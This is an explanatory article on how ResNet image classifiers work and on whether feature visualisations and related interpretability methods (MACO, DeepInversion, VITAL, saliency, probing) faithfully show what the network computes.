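# Visualising what ResNets encode for image classification, and testing whether the visualisations are faithful

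## What does a ResNet compute, and what does it mean to say that it encodes something?

A residual network, or ResNet, is a neural network that sorts images into categories. He, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft Research introduced the design in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015). A combination of six such networks won that year's ImageNet contest, in which programs assign photographs to 1,000 classes. In most earlier networks, each layer replaces its input with a new representation. A ResNet's layers are grouped into residual blocks, and each block computes a correction and adds it to the block's input.

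Training, rather than a programmer, sets a ResNet's weights (about 25.6 million numbers in ResNet-50), so reading the code does not reveal which visual properties lead to a given label. Researchers therefore try to turn the network's internal numbers into pictures. They generate images that strongly activate one part of the network, reconstruct photographs from a layer's output, or mark the pixels that contributed to a particular prediction. It is hard to establish whether these pictures describe the network correctly, and the answer depends on what the network computes and what each picture is supposed to show.

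### The operations

Image classification means giving an image one label from a fixed list. A ResNet does this mostly by convolution, in which a small grid of weights, called a filter, slides across the image. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the numbers beneath them and adds up the products. The results from one filter at all positions make up a channel, so a layer with 64 filters has 64 channels. A unit is whatever a visualisation treats as one item, which may be a channel, one position in a channel or a class output. A unit's activation is the number it outputs for a given image, and its receptive field is the region of the image that can affect that number.

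ResNets use two simpler operations alongside convolution. Batch normalisation re-centres and re-scales each channel to keep training stable. After training, it multiplies each channel by one fixed number and adds another. The ReLU (rectified linear unit) sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

The network's final layer gives each class a score, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the 1,000 logits into probabilities. The gradient of a logit lists how fast the logit changes when each pixel, or each weight, changes slightly. Training uses gradients with respect to the weights to adjust them, while many visualisation methods use gradients with respect to the pixels.

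### One photograph through ResNet-50

To prepare a photograph of a zebra for a ResNet, one usually resizes it to 256 pixels, cuts out the central 224×224, and standardises the three colour channels with fixed means and standard deviations, as described on the *resnet50* documentation page of PyTorch, a widely used software library. This leaves 150,528 numbers.

The first convolution has 64 filters of 7×7 pixels and moves two pixels at a time (a stride of 2), which yields a 112×112 grid with 64 channels. Max pooling then keeps the largest number in each 3×3 window, also with a stride of 2, and shrinks the grid to 56×56. Sixteen residual blocks follow, in four stages. At the start of stages 2, 3 and 4, the grid's height and width halve and the number of channels doubles.

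| Output of | Grid | ResNet-50 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 112×112 | 64 channels | 64 channels |
| Max pooling | 56×56 | 64 channels | 64 channels |
| Stage 1 | 56×56 | 3 blocks, 256 channels | 2 blocks, 64 channels |
| Stage 2 | 28×28 | 4 blocks, 512 channels | 2 blocks, 128 channels |
| Stage 3 | 14×14 | 6 blocks, 1,024 channels | 2 blocks, 256 channels |
| Stage 4 | 7×7 | 3 blocks, 2,048 channels | 2 blocks, 512 channels |
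| Average over positions | 1×1 | 2,048 numbers | 512 numbers |
| Linear layer | none | 1,000 logits | 1,000 logits |

Stage 4 of ResNet-50 outputs a 7×7×2048 array of activations, with 2,048 at each of 49 positions, one per channel. The network averages each channel over the 49 positions, which discards the information about where in the grid a response occurred. A linear layer then computes each logit as a weighted sum of the 2,048 averages plus a constant. Because averaging and weighting are both linear, each logit is also a sum of contributions from the 49 positions plus the constant, and several saliency methods rely on this.

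It is tempting to treat each of those 49 positions as a window onto the 32×32 pixels beneath it. The receptive field is far larger. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its width r from the filter widths k and strides s of successive layers:

r = 1 + Σₗ (kₗ − 1) · s₁s₂…sₗ₋₁

For the original ResNet-50 they obtain 483 pixels. The formula gives 427 for PyTorch's version, which halves the grid at a slightly later convolution within the block. Both exceed the width of the 224-pixel image, so a position near the middle of the final grid can depend on every pixel. But Luo, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that the pixels' influence follows a bell curve and occupies only a fraction of the theoretical field.

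Each residual block computes

y = ReLU(x + F(x))

where x is the block's input and F(x) the correction. In ResNet-50, F consists of three convolutions, a design called a bottleneck. In the second block of stage 1, for example, a 1×1 convolution reduces 256 channels to 64, a 3×3 convolution processes those 64, and another 1×1 convolution restores 256. Batch normalisation follows each convolution, and a ReLU follows the first two. There is no ReLU between the last convolution and the addition, as Longon (2024), in *Interpreting the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, points out for the smaller network, so F(x) can be negative and a block can lower a channel as well as raise it.

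The skip connection is the path that takes x to the addition. It comes in two kinds because x and F(x) must have the same shape to be added. Where the shapes already match, the skip connection is an identity, which passes x unchanged. Where they differ, it is a projection, in which a 1×1 convolution W followed by batch normalisation gives x the right shape, and the block computes y = ReLU(Wx + F(x)). Under the conditions in PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.resnet*, ResNet-50 has four projections, one at the start of each stage, and twelve identities. The channels of the residual stream, the running sum that the blocks read from and add to, therefore correspond from one block to the next only within a stage. Channel 25 of stage 2 has no special relation to channel 25 of stage 3, because the projection at the start of stage 3 mixes all the channels.

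Kaiming He and colleagues used this arrangement to make deep networks trainable. Without skip connections, their 34-layer network made more errors on ImageNet than their 18-layer one (28.54% against 27.94%). With skip connections, the 34-layer network made fewer (25.03% against 27.88%). If changing a block's input wouldn't help, the block can learn an F close to zero, which seems to be easier than learning to copy the input through several layers.

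ResNet-18 follows the same plan with eight blocks, each with two 3×3 convolutions and no bottleneck. The input to its first stage already has the required 64 channels, so three of the eight blocks have projection shortcuts and five have identity shortcuts. Longon chose ResNet-18 because, at 11.7 million weights, it is the smallest of the standard ResNets.

Architecture alone does not determine what a network learns. PyTorch distributes two sets of weights for ResNet-50, produced by different training recipes. The layers are identical, but one set ranks the correct class first for 76.1% of the ImageNet test photographs and the other for 80.9%. A claim about what ResNet-50 encodes therefore strictly applies to only one set of weights.

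### Three meanings of "encodes"

The claim that the network encodes stripes can be read in three ways. It may mean that stripes are recoverable, so one can tell from the activations of some layer whether the photograph contained stripes. It may mean that some unit responds to stripes. Or it may mean that the classifier uses stripes, so the logits would change if the stripes were absent and everything else stayed the same.

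A property of an image can be recoverable from several channels together even if none of them detects it alone. For example, suppose two channels in the last residual block have activations A = 2g + s and B = 2g, where s is 1 if a photograph contains stripes and 0 otherwise, and g is defined the same way for grass. Then s = A − B, so the two activations together determine whether the photograph contains stripes. But neither channel is a stripe detector, because B does not depend on stripes, and A is 2 for a lawn without stripes but only 1 for a striped shirt with no grass in the photograph.

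Suppose the block's last convolution now subtracts B from A and writes the difference to an output channel C. C is 1 for every striped photograph and 0 for all others, so the network now has a unit that responds to stripes. Its effect on the classification still depends on the linear layer. If C has a weight of zero for all 1,000 classes, and no other channel draws on A or B, removing the stripes changes no logit. If C instead has a weight of 5 for "zebra", stripes add 5 to the zebra logit.

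Conversely, a linear layer with direct access to A and B could weight them +5 and −5. The classifier would then use stripes even though no single unit responds specifically to stripes.

Real networks show similar gaps. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects cases from neuroscience and machine learning. In the prefrontal cortex, Rigotti and colleagues (2013) could still decode task variables after leaving out the neurons that were individually selective for them. In artificial networks, Morcos and colleagues (2018) found that a unit's selectivity is sometimes a poor guide to how much the task depends on it. But Bau and colleagues (2020) changed the behaviour of networks by manipulating units with a recognisable meaning. So finding a selective unit is not enough to establish whether the network depends on it.

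Recoverability is the weakest of the three claims and is easy to overrate, because stripes can be recovered even from the raw pixels, before the network has processed them. How much can be recovered also depends on the decoder, usually a small classifier, called a probe, that researchers train on the activations. They disagree about how powerful a probe should be, since a powerful one may compute the feature itself and a weak one may miss information that the activations contain. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) therefore treats recoverability as relative to a decoder and uses networks with random weights as its baseline.

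A probe can also detect the wrong property. If the photographs of stripes in its training set mostly show savannah, a probe meant to detect stripes may detect dry grass instead. *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes a comparable failure with text, in which probes that did well on a set of statements did far worse on the negated versions, and some probes scored below chance.

Even clear evidence that a ResNet encodes something doesn't show that the network uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that a representation can contain leftovers of earlier processing that no later step accesses. Such leftovers are likely in a ResNet because its identity skip connections carry information forward whether or not any later block needs it.

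Each family of visualisation addresses one of these meanings. Inversion reconstructs an image from a layer's activations to show what information can be recovered from them. Feature visualisation optimises an image to show what a unit responds to. A saliency map scores each pixel or region of an image by its importance to one output, so it concerns what the network uses. Crisp stripes in a reconstruction of a zebra are not evidence that the zebra logit depends on them. A generated image full of stripes is not evidence of this either, because it doesn't show how the rest of the network uses the channel. A saliency map that highlights the animal's flank is stronger evidence, but it only marks a location, and the logit could depend on the flank's colour or outline instead of its stripes.

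### Faithful and plausible

A visualisation is faithful if it is correct about what the network computes, and plausible if it convinces a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued for keeping the two apart in work on language, and the distinction also applies to pictures. If a network labels zebras by the savannah behind them, a saliency map that neatly outlines the animal is plausible but unfaithful. A faithful map would highlight the grass, even though that looks like a malfunction. A viewer who prefers the outline is assuming that the network recognises zebras as people do, which is the point in question.

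An observation supports a claim only if it would be less likely were the claim false. A program could find and shade the most prominent object in a photograph without any access to the classifier. Its maps would look sensible whether the network was good, bad or untrained. A sensible-looking map is therefore very weak evidence that the method that produced it depends on the network.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. This is true for an ordinary network and an ordinary photograph, but slightly too strong as a general claim, because an experimenter who has planted a cause in the training data knows part of the answer.

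They give the same warning about usefulness, using an imaginary system that highlights words in a text. It highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation when the model is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model and would perform better, although the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) argues that implausible explanations are the really useful ones. A faithful picture that surprises its viewer is indeed more useful than one that confirms a guess, but broken methods also produce surprising pictures, so strangeness is not a reason to trust a picture more.

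Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Any explanation simpler than the network leaves something out and will be wrong for some inputs, so Jacovi and Goldberg propose asking how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. Measures of faithfulness can conflict, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that evaluators must specify and justify the comparison they make.

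Several kinds of test measure whether a visualisation is faithful, instead of relying on the viewer's impression. A randomisation test replaces the learned weights with random ones and checks whether the picture changes; if it stays the same, it cannot reflect what the network learned. Deletion and insertion tests remove or restore pixels in the order of importance given by a saliency map and track the class score. Otsuki, Iida and colleagues (2024) used them in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet* to rate their saliency method for ResNet-50. Experimenters can also give the network a known cause for its decisions, for instance by training it to rely on a particular mark, and check whether the map highlights it. They can have people predict the network's output from the image and its explanation, and score the predictions against the actual output rather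 than asking whether people like the picture. Ablation switches off part of the network, or holds it constant, to see how the network's behaviour changes. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, deleted single blocks from a trained 110-layer ResNet and in most cases saw no noticeable loss of accuracy, whereas deleting any one layer of a network without skip connections reduced it to guessing. An ablation that has no effect on a ResNet is therefore only weak evidence that the ablated part had no role.

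## How can an image be generated that shows what a channel responds to?

The simplest way to learn what a channel responds to is to run a large set of photographs through the network and look at the ones that activate the channel most strongly. This doesn't require generating an image. Longon does this for ResNet-18 and shows the nine photographs from ImageNet's validation set that most strongly activate a channel beside the images generated for it.

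These photographs are ordinary, varied inputs, and one can inspect those that produce moderate activations as well as extreme ones. But each photograph contains many things. The textbook chapter *Learned Features* points out that if the top nine all show a dog with a tennis ball, the channel may respond to the dog, the ball or both. Looking at more photographs shows which only if the collection includes dogs and balls each without the other.

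Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) give this as a main reason for generating images instead in *Feature Visualization*. They argue that optimisation separates the causes of an activation from what merely accompanies them. If an image starts as noise and changes only in ways that raise the activation, a dog should not appear when the channel responds only to the ball. This argument holds only if nothing else shapes the image, but in practice other factors always do.

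### Activation maximisation

Researchers call the basic procedure activation maximisation. One first chooses an objective a(I), the number that the image I should make as large as possible. This is the activation of the unit being visualised, averaged over all positions if the unit is a whole channel. The image starts as random noise. The software then computes the gradient of a with respect to every pixel, with the network's weights held constant, and moves each pixel a small step in the direction that raises a:

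I ← I + η · ∂a/∂I

where η sets the size of the step. It repeats this hundreds or thousands of times.

To visualise a class, one can maximise either its logit or its probability. Olah and colleagues got better images from the logit. The usual explanation is that optimisation can raise the probability of "zebra" by lowering the logits of the other 999 classes, without making the image look any more like a zebra. Maximising the logit also has a weakness, because an image with a high zebra logit can have an even higher logit for another class.

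Optimising the pixels this way produces an image full of fine, meaningless texture to which the unit responds strongly. The objective does not constrain how neighbouring pixels relate to each other, so the optimiser can combine thousands of tiny changes that each raise the activation slightly but never occur together in a photograph. Olah and colleagues connect these patterns with adversarial examples, which are images altered almost invisibly so that a network mislabels them. They do not claim to understand the patterns fully, but they trace part of the problem to strided convolutions and pooling, both used in ResNet-50, which create checkerboard patterns in the gradient.

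Researchers usually combine several remedies. One is to subtract a penalty and maximise a(I) − λR(I), where R measures an undesirable property of the image and λ sets the penalty's weight. A common choice for R is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Blurring the image after each step has a similar effect. Both suppress noise but also sharp edges, which may be what the channel detects.

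With jitter, the software shifts the image by a few random pixels before each step, and often rotates or rescales it slightly. This favours shapes that excite the unit in any of the shifted positions over textures that excite it only when they line up exactly with the network's grid.

The Fourier parameterisation changes what the optimiser adjusts. Any image is a sum of waves, from broad ones that make up smooth shading to fine ones that make up texture. Instead of pixels, the optimiser adjusts the coefficients z of these waves, and the image is

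I = FT⁻¹(z ⊙ w)

where FT⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform, ⊙ multiplies element by element, and w boosts the broad waves. Each step now changes smooth shading faster than fine texture. Olah and colleagues stress that this doesn't alter which images are optimal. It only alters the route, and therefore which of many local optima the search ends in. Fine detail can still build up if the gradient keeps favouring it.

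Another method searches only among the outputs of a second network trained to generate realistic images. The results look the most like photographs, but it is unclear which parts of each image come from the classifier and which from the generator.

Olah and colleagues place all these options on a scale from unconstrained optimisation to photographs from the dataset. Unconstrained optimisation avoids misleading correlations but produces patterns that have little to do with the network's ordinary use. In the photographs, the dog and the ball appear together, so moving towards realism brings back the ambiguity that optimisation was meant to remove.

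A single optimised image can mislead even when it is clean. In GoogLeNet, an older network without skip connections, Olah and colleagues optimised an image for one unit and got what looked like the tops of dogs' heads. They then generated several images at once, adding a term to the objective that rewarded differences between them. Some had no eyes, and one had edges curving the other way, which suggested that the unit responds to fur. Photographs from the dataset broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon with the texture and colour of dog fur. Here the photographs were more useful for checking a specific guess than they would have been for suggesting it.

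### Optimising before the ReLU

Optimisation can fail to start when the channel is read from the output of a residual block, because the block ends with a ReLU applied to the sum x + F(x). For example, if the starting noise gives a sum of −0.8 at the target position, the ReLU outputs 0. A change in the pixels that raised the sum to −0.79 would still leave the output at 0, so the gradient with respect to every pixel is zero and the optimiser cannot take its first step.

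The solution is to maximise the sum before the ReLU, so that the rise from −0.8 to −0.79 counts. When the sum is positive, it equals the ReLU's output, so the two objectives are the same. Longon implemented this in ResNet-18 by adding identity layers between the addition and the ReLU. These layers output their input unchanged, which let the software read the value at that point. Zero gradients were also a problem in the network's first residual block, whose input comes from max pooling, and Longon left that block out of the study.

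Longon also had to adjust the jitter. With the default of 16 pixels, the finished image often failed to activate the chosen position strongly in the early blocks. This is probably because the receptive field at the end of ResNet-18's first stage is only 43 pixels wide, so a shift of 16 pixels moves more than a third of the pattern out of it. Longon turned jitter off for the two earliest blocks studied, used 4 pixels for parts of the middle of the network and kept 16 for the later blocks. Reducing the jitter made the images less readable but the activations more accurate.

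### Fixing the spectrum: MACO

The Fourier recipe works well on older networks and poorly on deeper ones. To find out why, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) generated images for all 1,000 classes of a vision transformer, a newer type of classifier, and averaged their spectra (*Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*). The images had far more energy in the fine waves than ImageNet photographs do. Images generated from older networks showed no such excess. Boosting the broad waves slows the build-up of fine texture but does not prevent it in a deep enough network.

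Their method, MACO, prevents it outright. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests fall. MACO sets the magnitudes r to their average over a collection of photographs and optimises only the phases φ:

I = FT⁻¹(r · e^{iφ})

The image always has as much fine texture as an average photograph, and the optimiser changes only where that texture appears. Fel and colleagues chose to optimise the phase because experiments on human vision indicate that people recognise objects mainly by phase. Optimising only the phase halves the number of values to adjust, and the method then needs only two random transformations, cropping and added noise.

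Making the images more realistic weakened the response in a test on another vision transformer. The full method reached a mean class logit of 5.1. Removing the random crops raised the logit to 8.2, and removing the noise as well raised it to 11.7, but the images moved further from real photographs of the class. The image that a person can read is therefore the one the unit responds to most within a set that the experimenter has chosen, and images outside that set can produce a stronger response.

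Fel and colleagues also tested whether the images help people predict how a network responds. They showed 174 participants generated images for an output unit, then two copies of one photograph, each with a different part covered, and asked which copy would activate the unit more. The networks were VGG16, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. Participants who saw MACO images chose correctly more often than those who saw Fourier images, and the Fourier group did not differ significantly from a control group that saw no generated images.

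However, every unit in this test was a class output. Someone who recognises a shark in the generated image can pick the copy in which the shark is visible, and will usually be right about any competent classifier. The result shows that MACO images convey the class, but it is weaker evidence that they convey how ResNet-50 in particular recognises it.

### Fixing the statistics: DeepInversion

MACO constrains the pixels but not the network's internal activations. *Dreaming to Distill* (Yin, Molchanov and colleagues, 2019) had earlier constrained the activations, using the running mean and variance that each batch normalisation layer in a ResNet keeps for every channel during training. These numbers summarise how the channel behaved on the training photographs, and anyone who has the network also has them.

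Their method, DeepInversion, adds a penalty for departing from them:

R(I) = Σₗ ‖μₗ(I) − mₗ‖ + Σₗ ‖σ²ₗ(I) − vₗ‖

Here μₗ(I) and σ²ₗ(I) are the channel means and variances that the generated images produce at layer l, and mₗ and vₗ are the stored ones. The optimiser minimises this penalty together with the total variation, the classification error for the intended class, and a penalty on large pixel values. Describing a channel by its mean and variance amounts to assuming its activations follow a bell curve.

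Yin and colleagues built the method to train new networks without the original photographs. They made 140,000 images from a ResNet-50 that was 77.3% accurate and trained a new ResNet-50 on those images alone. The new network reached 73.8% accuracy on real photographs. Four other classifiers assigned images made from ResNet-50 to the intended class between 80% and 94% of the time, compared with 7% to 28% for images optimised with the pixel penalties alone.

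That is good evidence that the stored statistics and the class outputs together hold a great deal of information about ImageNet. It is less clear how to interpret any particular picture. The generated images have similar colours and simplified backgrounds, with plain green for grass and plain blue for ocean. Yin and colleagues suggest that the network may keep only the background information that classification requires, which would be a finding about the network. Alternatively, they suggest, the similarity may come from starting every image from the same kind of noise. They also saw the style change with the optimiser's settings, which is a reason to be cautious about the first explanation.

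The stored statistics also describe all 1,000 ImageNet classes together, and a single photograph of a zebra needn't match them. A batch of images can match them jointly, so DeepInversion generates many images at once. It works only for class outputs, so it is of little help for a channel in the middle of the network.

### Matching real photographs: VITAL

In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) generate an image whose activations are distributed like those of real reference photographs, rather than one that maximises an activation. They match the whole distribution instead of two summary numbers because they found that activations inside the network often do not follow a bell curve.

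For a class, VITAL uses 50 random training photographs of that class as references. For an inner channel, it uses the 50 image patches that activate the channel most, each from a different photograph, and generates an image from what they have in common.

VITAL compares the generated image with the references one channel at a time. For example, a channel with four positions might have activations of (0, 3, 1, 0) and (5, 0, 0, 1) on two references. VITAL sorts each list, which gives (0, 0, 1, 3) and (0, 0, 1, 5), and averages them to get a target of (0, 0, 1, 4). If the generated image repeats one pattern and produces (4, 4, 0, 4), the sorted list is (0, 4, 4, 4). The squared differences from the target are 0, 16, 9 and 0, so the loss is their mean, 6.25. Removing two of the three copies would lower the loss. Such repetition spoils many Fourier and MACO images, and VITAL penalises it unless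 the references show it too.

Sorting also discards position, so the loss is the same wherever in the image the strong activation occurs. Görgün and colleagues report that this led to a Persian cat with an unrealistic structure and to poor images of ambulances and vacuum cleaners, whose parts need a particular arrangement.

The comparison of the methods used ResNet-50 and three images per class. The first measure was how often ResNet-50 itself gives a generated image the intended label. The second was how often CLIP, a separate model that matches images with written descriptions, does the same.

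| Images | ResNet-50 gives the intended class | CLIP gives the intended class |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier | 21.3% | 6.7% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| Real photographs | not applicable | 69.1% |

Fourier and MACO maximise the logit of the intended class without suppressing the other logits, which can explain their low scores. For one MACO image of a Maltese dog, ResNet-50's top prediction was a silky terrier and its second was a coral reef. DeepInversion's 100% is expected because it minimises the classification error directly. The method depends heavily on generating images in batches. When Görgün and colleagues generated its images singly instead of in batches of 64, CLIP's score fell from 29.9% to 4.7%.

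The figures for the two weaker methods also depend on the implementation. When Fel and colleagues made MACO images from a later variant of ResNet-50, six other classifiers recognised between 82% and 97% of them. This is hard to reconcile with a ResNet-50 that recognises only 29% of the MACO images made from it. The two tests used different networks, image sizes and software, and it is unclear which of these differences matters. The Fourier images in the table were also made with only MACO's two transformations, whereas Olah and colleagues used around a dozen. VITAL's lead is large, but its size is probably specific to these settings.

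Görgün and colleagues then asked 58 volunteers to judge the images in three ways. Participants scored from 1 to 5 how well an image fitted a given class name. They also scored how well an image for an inner channel fitted photographs that excite that channel. Finally, they described images in their own words, without hints, and the researchers used a language model to measure how close each description was to the true class name. VITAL did best on all three tasks. Its median similarity on the free descriptions was more than 0.2 above that of the other methods, where 1 is a perfect match.

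The free descriptions are the strongest of these results, because participants had no label to agree with. The scores for inner channels are weaker evidence, because participants judged whether VITAL's image resembled the patches that activate the channel most, and VITAL optimises the image to resemble such patches.

### Does a recognisable image have to be a faithful one?

The table and the 58-person study establish that VITAL's images are recognisable, but not that they show what ResNet-50 has learned about each class.

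The 99.9% score confirms that VITAL's optimisation succeeded, but it does not show which features ResNet-50 uses to recognise a class. VITAL matches the sorted activations of each channel in the last stage to those of the 50 reference photographs. If the sorted lists match, so do their averages, and ResNet-50 computes its logits from those averages alone. A perfectly matched image therefore has exactly the average logits of the photographs. Because ResNet-50 labels most of its training photographs correctly, it will also label the generated image correctly, whether it recognises zebras by their stripes or by the savannah.

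CLIP's 66.6% is independent of ResNet-50, so it doesn't show that the images contain information about ResNet-50. A photograph of a zebra would score just as well with CLIP and would contain no such information. A method that copies the properties of 50 zebra photographs should score nearly as well as the photographs.

An experiment by Görgün and colleagues gives some idea of how much the references contribute. They added 5, 10 and then 20 photographs from outside the class to the reference set. CLIP's score fell from 66.6% to 61.0%, 56.2% and 47.3%, while ResNet-50 still gave the intended label to at least 99.8% of the images. The network's weights were the same throughout, so any changes in the images came from the added photographs. Görgün and colleagues present the results as evidence of robustness, and the images do remain better than those of earlier methods.

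The problem from the dog and tennis ball example recurs here. If the patches that activate a beak detector mostly show birds on lawns, their activations share a response to grass, and an image that matches those activations will contain grass whether or not the detector uses it. The reverse error is also possible. Fel and colleagues note that an informative image, particularly of a spurious feature, may have to look unlike a natural photograph. A method tied to natural photographs would tend to hide such a feature.

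Görgün and colleagues use relevance weighting to address the first of these errors. For inner channels, VITAL multiplies each activation by a relevance score before matching. It computes the score with layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that traces a unit's output back through the layers to the activations that contributed to it. An earlier channel that responds to grass may be highly active in every reference, but if it contributes nothing to the beak detector, its relevance and the product are near zero, so the optimisation does not favour drawing grass. They illustrate this with a ResNet-50 unit that detects ears. In one of its reference photographs, an earlier channel is active on the ears and another on the background, but only the activation on the ears receives a high relevance score.

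This is the right kind of reply, because it uses the network to determine which shared features matter. But it does not cover the class images in the table, which VITAL made without relevance weighting. Görgün and colleagues tried the weighting on classes separately. For the mushroom class "agaric", the unweighted image shows a whole mushroom, while the weighted one keeps only the cap and spore colour. They describe this as a trade-off between an image people can interpret and one faithful to the network's reasoning, and for classes they chose the interpretable image. So by their own account, the images that came close to real photographs on CLIP are the less faithful version.

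For inner channels, where VITAL does use the weighting, they report two tests in which the result depends on the network's responses. The first compares a channel's response to its generated images with its response to the 50 photographs that excite it most. Over 90 channels, they calculated a score that is 0.5 if the images and photographs excite the channel equally and 1 if every generated image excites it more than every photograph. VITAL scored 0.56, Fourier 0.31 and MACO 0.26. VITAL's images therefore excite a channel about as much as its best photographs do, while those from the other two methods excite it less, even though these methods maximise activation and VITAL does not. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) doubt that networks process generated images as they do photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, they report the opposite result for standard Fourier images, which usually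 produced much larger activations than photographs. The settings probably matter here too.

In the second test, 42 people did the task with the covered photographs. For inner channels, they chose correctly 95.2% of the time with VITAL, 88.9% with MACO and 87.3% with Fourier images. Görgün and colleagues give no figure for people who saw no generated image. Since even the lowest score was high, some of the questions may have been easy to answer from the photographs alone. The test also covered only nine channels.

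Neither test compares weighted and unweighted images of the same channel. The claim that the weighting itself makes the images more faithful therefore rests on examples like the ear and the mushroom, and on trust in the relevance scores. If those scores are mistakenly high for the grass, VITAL will include it in the image.

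## Do generated images explain how the network treats photographs?

If a generated image explains how a network responds to photographs, the network should process it in much the same way as photographs with the same content. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on class outputs, because each is meant to respond to a known class. For example, the activations that lead to a high "cat" logit should be similar for a generated cat and a photographed one.

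### Comparing activations layer by layer

For each layer, Geirhos and colleagues compared all the activations that a generated image produces with those that a photograph of the same class produces. They ranked each set by size and used Spearman's rank correlation to measure how well the two rankings agree. The correlation is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

A raw correlation is hard to interpret, because any two images will share some activity. They therefore calculated two baselines for each layer: the average correlation between photographs of the same class, s_same, and between photographs of different classes, s_diff. The scaled similarity of a generated image, whose raw correlation with photographs of its class is s_gen, is

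(s_gen − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff)

Suppose that in some layer two cat photographs correlate at 0.30, a cat photograph and an aeroplane photograph at 0.20, and a generated cat and a cat photograph at 0.21. The scaled similarity is then (0.21 − 0.20)/(0.30 − 0.20) = 0.1. A value of 1 means that the generated cat resembles cat photographs as closely as they resemble each other, and a value of 0 means that it resembles them no more than an aeroplane does.

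The network was GoogLeNet, also called Inception-V1, and the images were generated with the Fourier method of Olah and colleagues. Comparing all 1,000 classes would have taken about 1,800 years of computing, so the test used ten random classes, ten generated images per class, and only photographs that the network classified correctly. The scaled similarity stayed close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

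A low value in the earliest layers is not surprising, since a generated cat need not have the same edges and colours as a photographed one. The middle layers matter more, because Olah and colleagues described some of them as responding to parts of objects, and a good picture of a cat should contain the parts of a cat. The rise in the last layers is weak evidence in the images' favour, because the optimiser made the images to produce a high logit for the class, and the last layers compute that logit.

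Geirhos and colleagues tested whether generated images do badly because they are off-distribution, in which case any unfamiliar image might do as badly. They recalculated the baselines with two other collections of photographs, one of which (NINCO) contains no ImageNet classes. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same class in these collections still resembled each other far more than generated images resembled ImageNet photographs. This rules out the simplest version of the explanation. But both photographs in each pair came from the same unfamiliar collection, whereas the generated images were compared with ImageNet photographs. A closer test would be to compare ImageNet photographs with, for example, drawings of the same class.

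The test is also sensitive to position, because the correlation compares activations position by position (802,816 of them in the largest layer). A generated image with cat faces all over it could activate the same channels as a photograph of one cat, but in different places, and would score poorly. The same-class baseline allows for some of this, since cats appear in different parts of different photographs. Averaging each channel over positions before comparing would show how much of the gap is due to layout.

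GoogLeNet has no skip connections, so the result is not direct evidence about ResNets, and Geirhos and colleagues accept that other networks might give different results. It is hard to guess whether a ResNet would process generated and real images more similarly or less similarly than GoogLeNet does. A ResNet's identity skip connections carry activations forward within a stage, so a difference between generated and real images in an early block could persist into later blocks, or the later blocks could add corrections that reduce it.

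Geirhos and colleagues recommend the test for new visualisation methods. The test would be less informative for a method such as VITAL, which Görgün and colleagues designed to match the activations of photographs. They match activations in five layers when generating class images, so high similarity in those layers would mostly confirm that the optimisation had worked.

Passing the test would not prove that an image is faithful. Geirhos and colleagues point out that if every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, a realistic image of a cow on grass would pass even if the unit it is meant to depict responds only to the grass.

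### The maximum does not determine the rest

Geirhos and colleagues also altered a layer of a trained ResNet-50 so that all 512 of its units gave near-identical visualisations, without changing the network's accuracy on ImageNet. Units that respond differently to photographs can therefore have near-identical visualisations. Few people have a reason to tamper with a network like this, but an auditor who relied on the visualisations could not rule it out.

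Tampering is not needed to see why this is possible. Activation maximisation finds the input at which a function is largest, and functions with the same maximum can differ everywhere else. Take a unit whose activation depends only on x, the contrast of the stripes in an image, from 0 (no stripes) to 1 (black on white). Here are two such units:

| Stripe contrast x | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
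| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Unit A responds only to bold stripes, while unit B also responds to faint ones. An image of black and white stripes maximises both, and a blank image minimises both. (Unit B reaches its maximum at a contrast of 0.5 and stays there, but giving the flat parts a very slight slope would make the extremes unique and change little else.) Someone who sees only these two images cannot tell how either unit responds at a contrast of 0.5. Unit A's response there is 0 and unit B's is 1, so the safest prediction is 0.5, which is wrong by half the range for both.

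The theorem generalises this sketch. Suppose a viewer knows the images that minimise and maximise a unit f, and the two activations f_min and f_max that they produce. The viewer may use any rule D to turn this information into a prediction D(x) for every possible image x. Then for any unit f there is another unit f′ with exactly the same visualisation for which

maxₓ |f′(x) − D(x)| ≥ (f_max − f_min)/2

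No rule for predicting a new image's activation from the pictures can guarantee a smaller worst-case error than ignoring them and always guessing the midpoint between f_min and f_max. A second theorem extends this result to the easier task of deciding whether the activation will be closer to the maximum or the minimum.

Geirhos and colleagues show that most kinds of extra knowledge about the unit do not exclude enough of the alternatives. Both theorems hold for neural networks in general, for networks trained to minimise their average error, for functions that only rise or only fall, and for functions made of linear pieces. A trained ResNet belongs to this last group, because convolution, fixed batch normalisation, max pooling and ReLUs produce only linear pieces. For convex functions, which curve only upwards, the unavoidable error is smaller, but still a quarter of the range.

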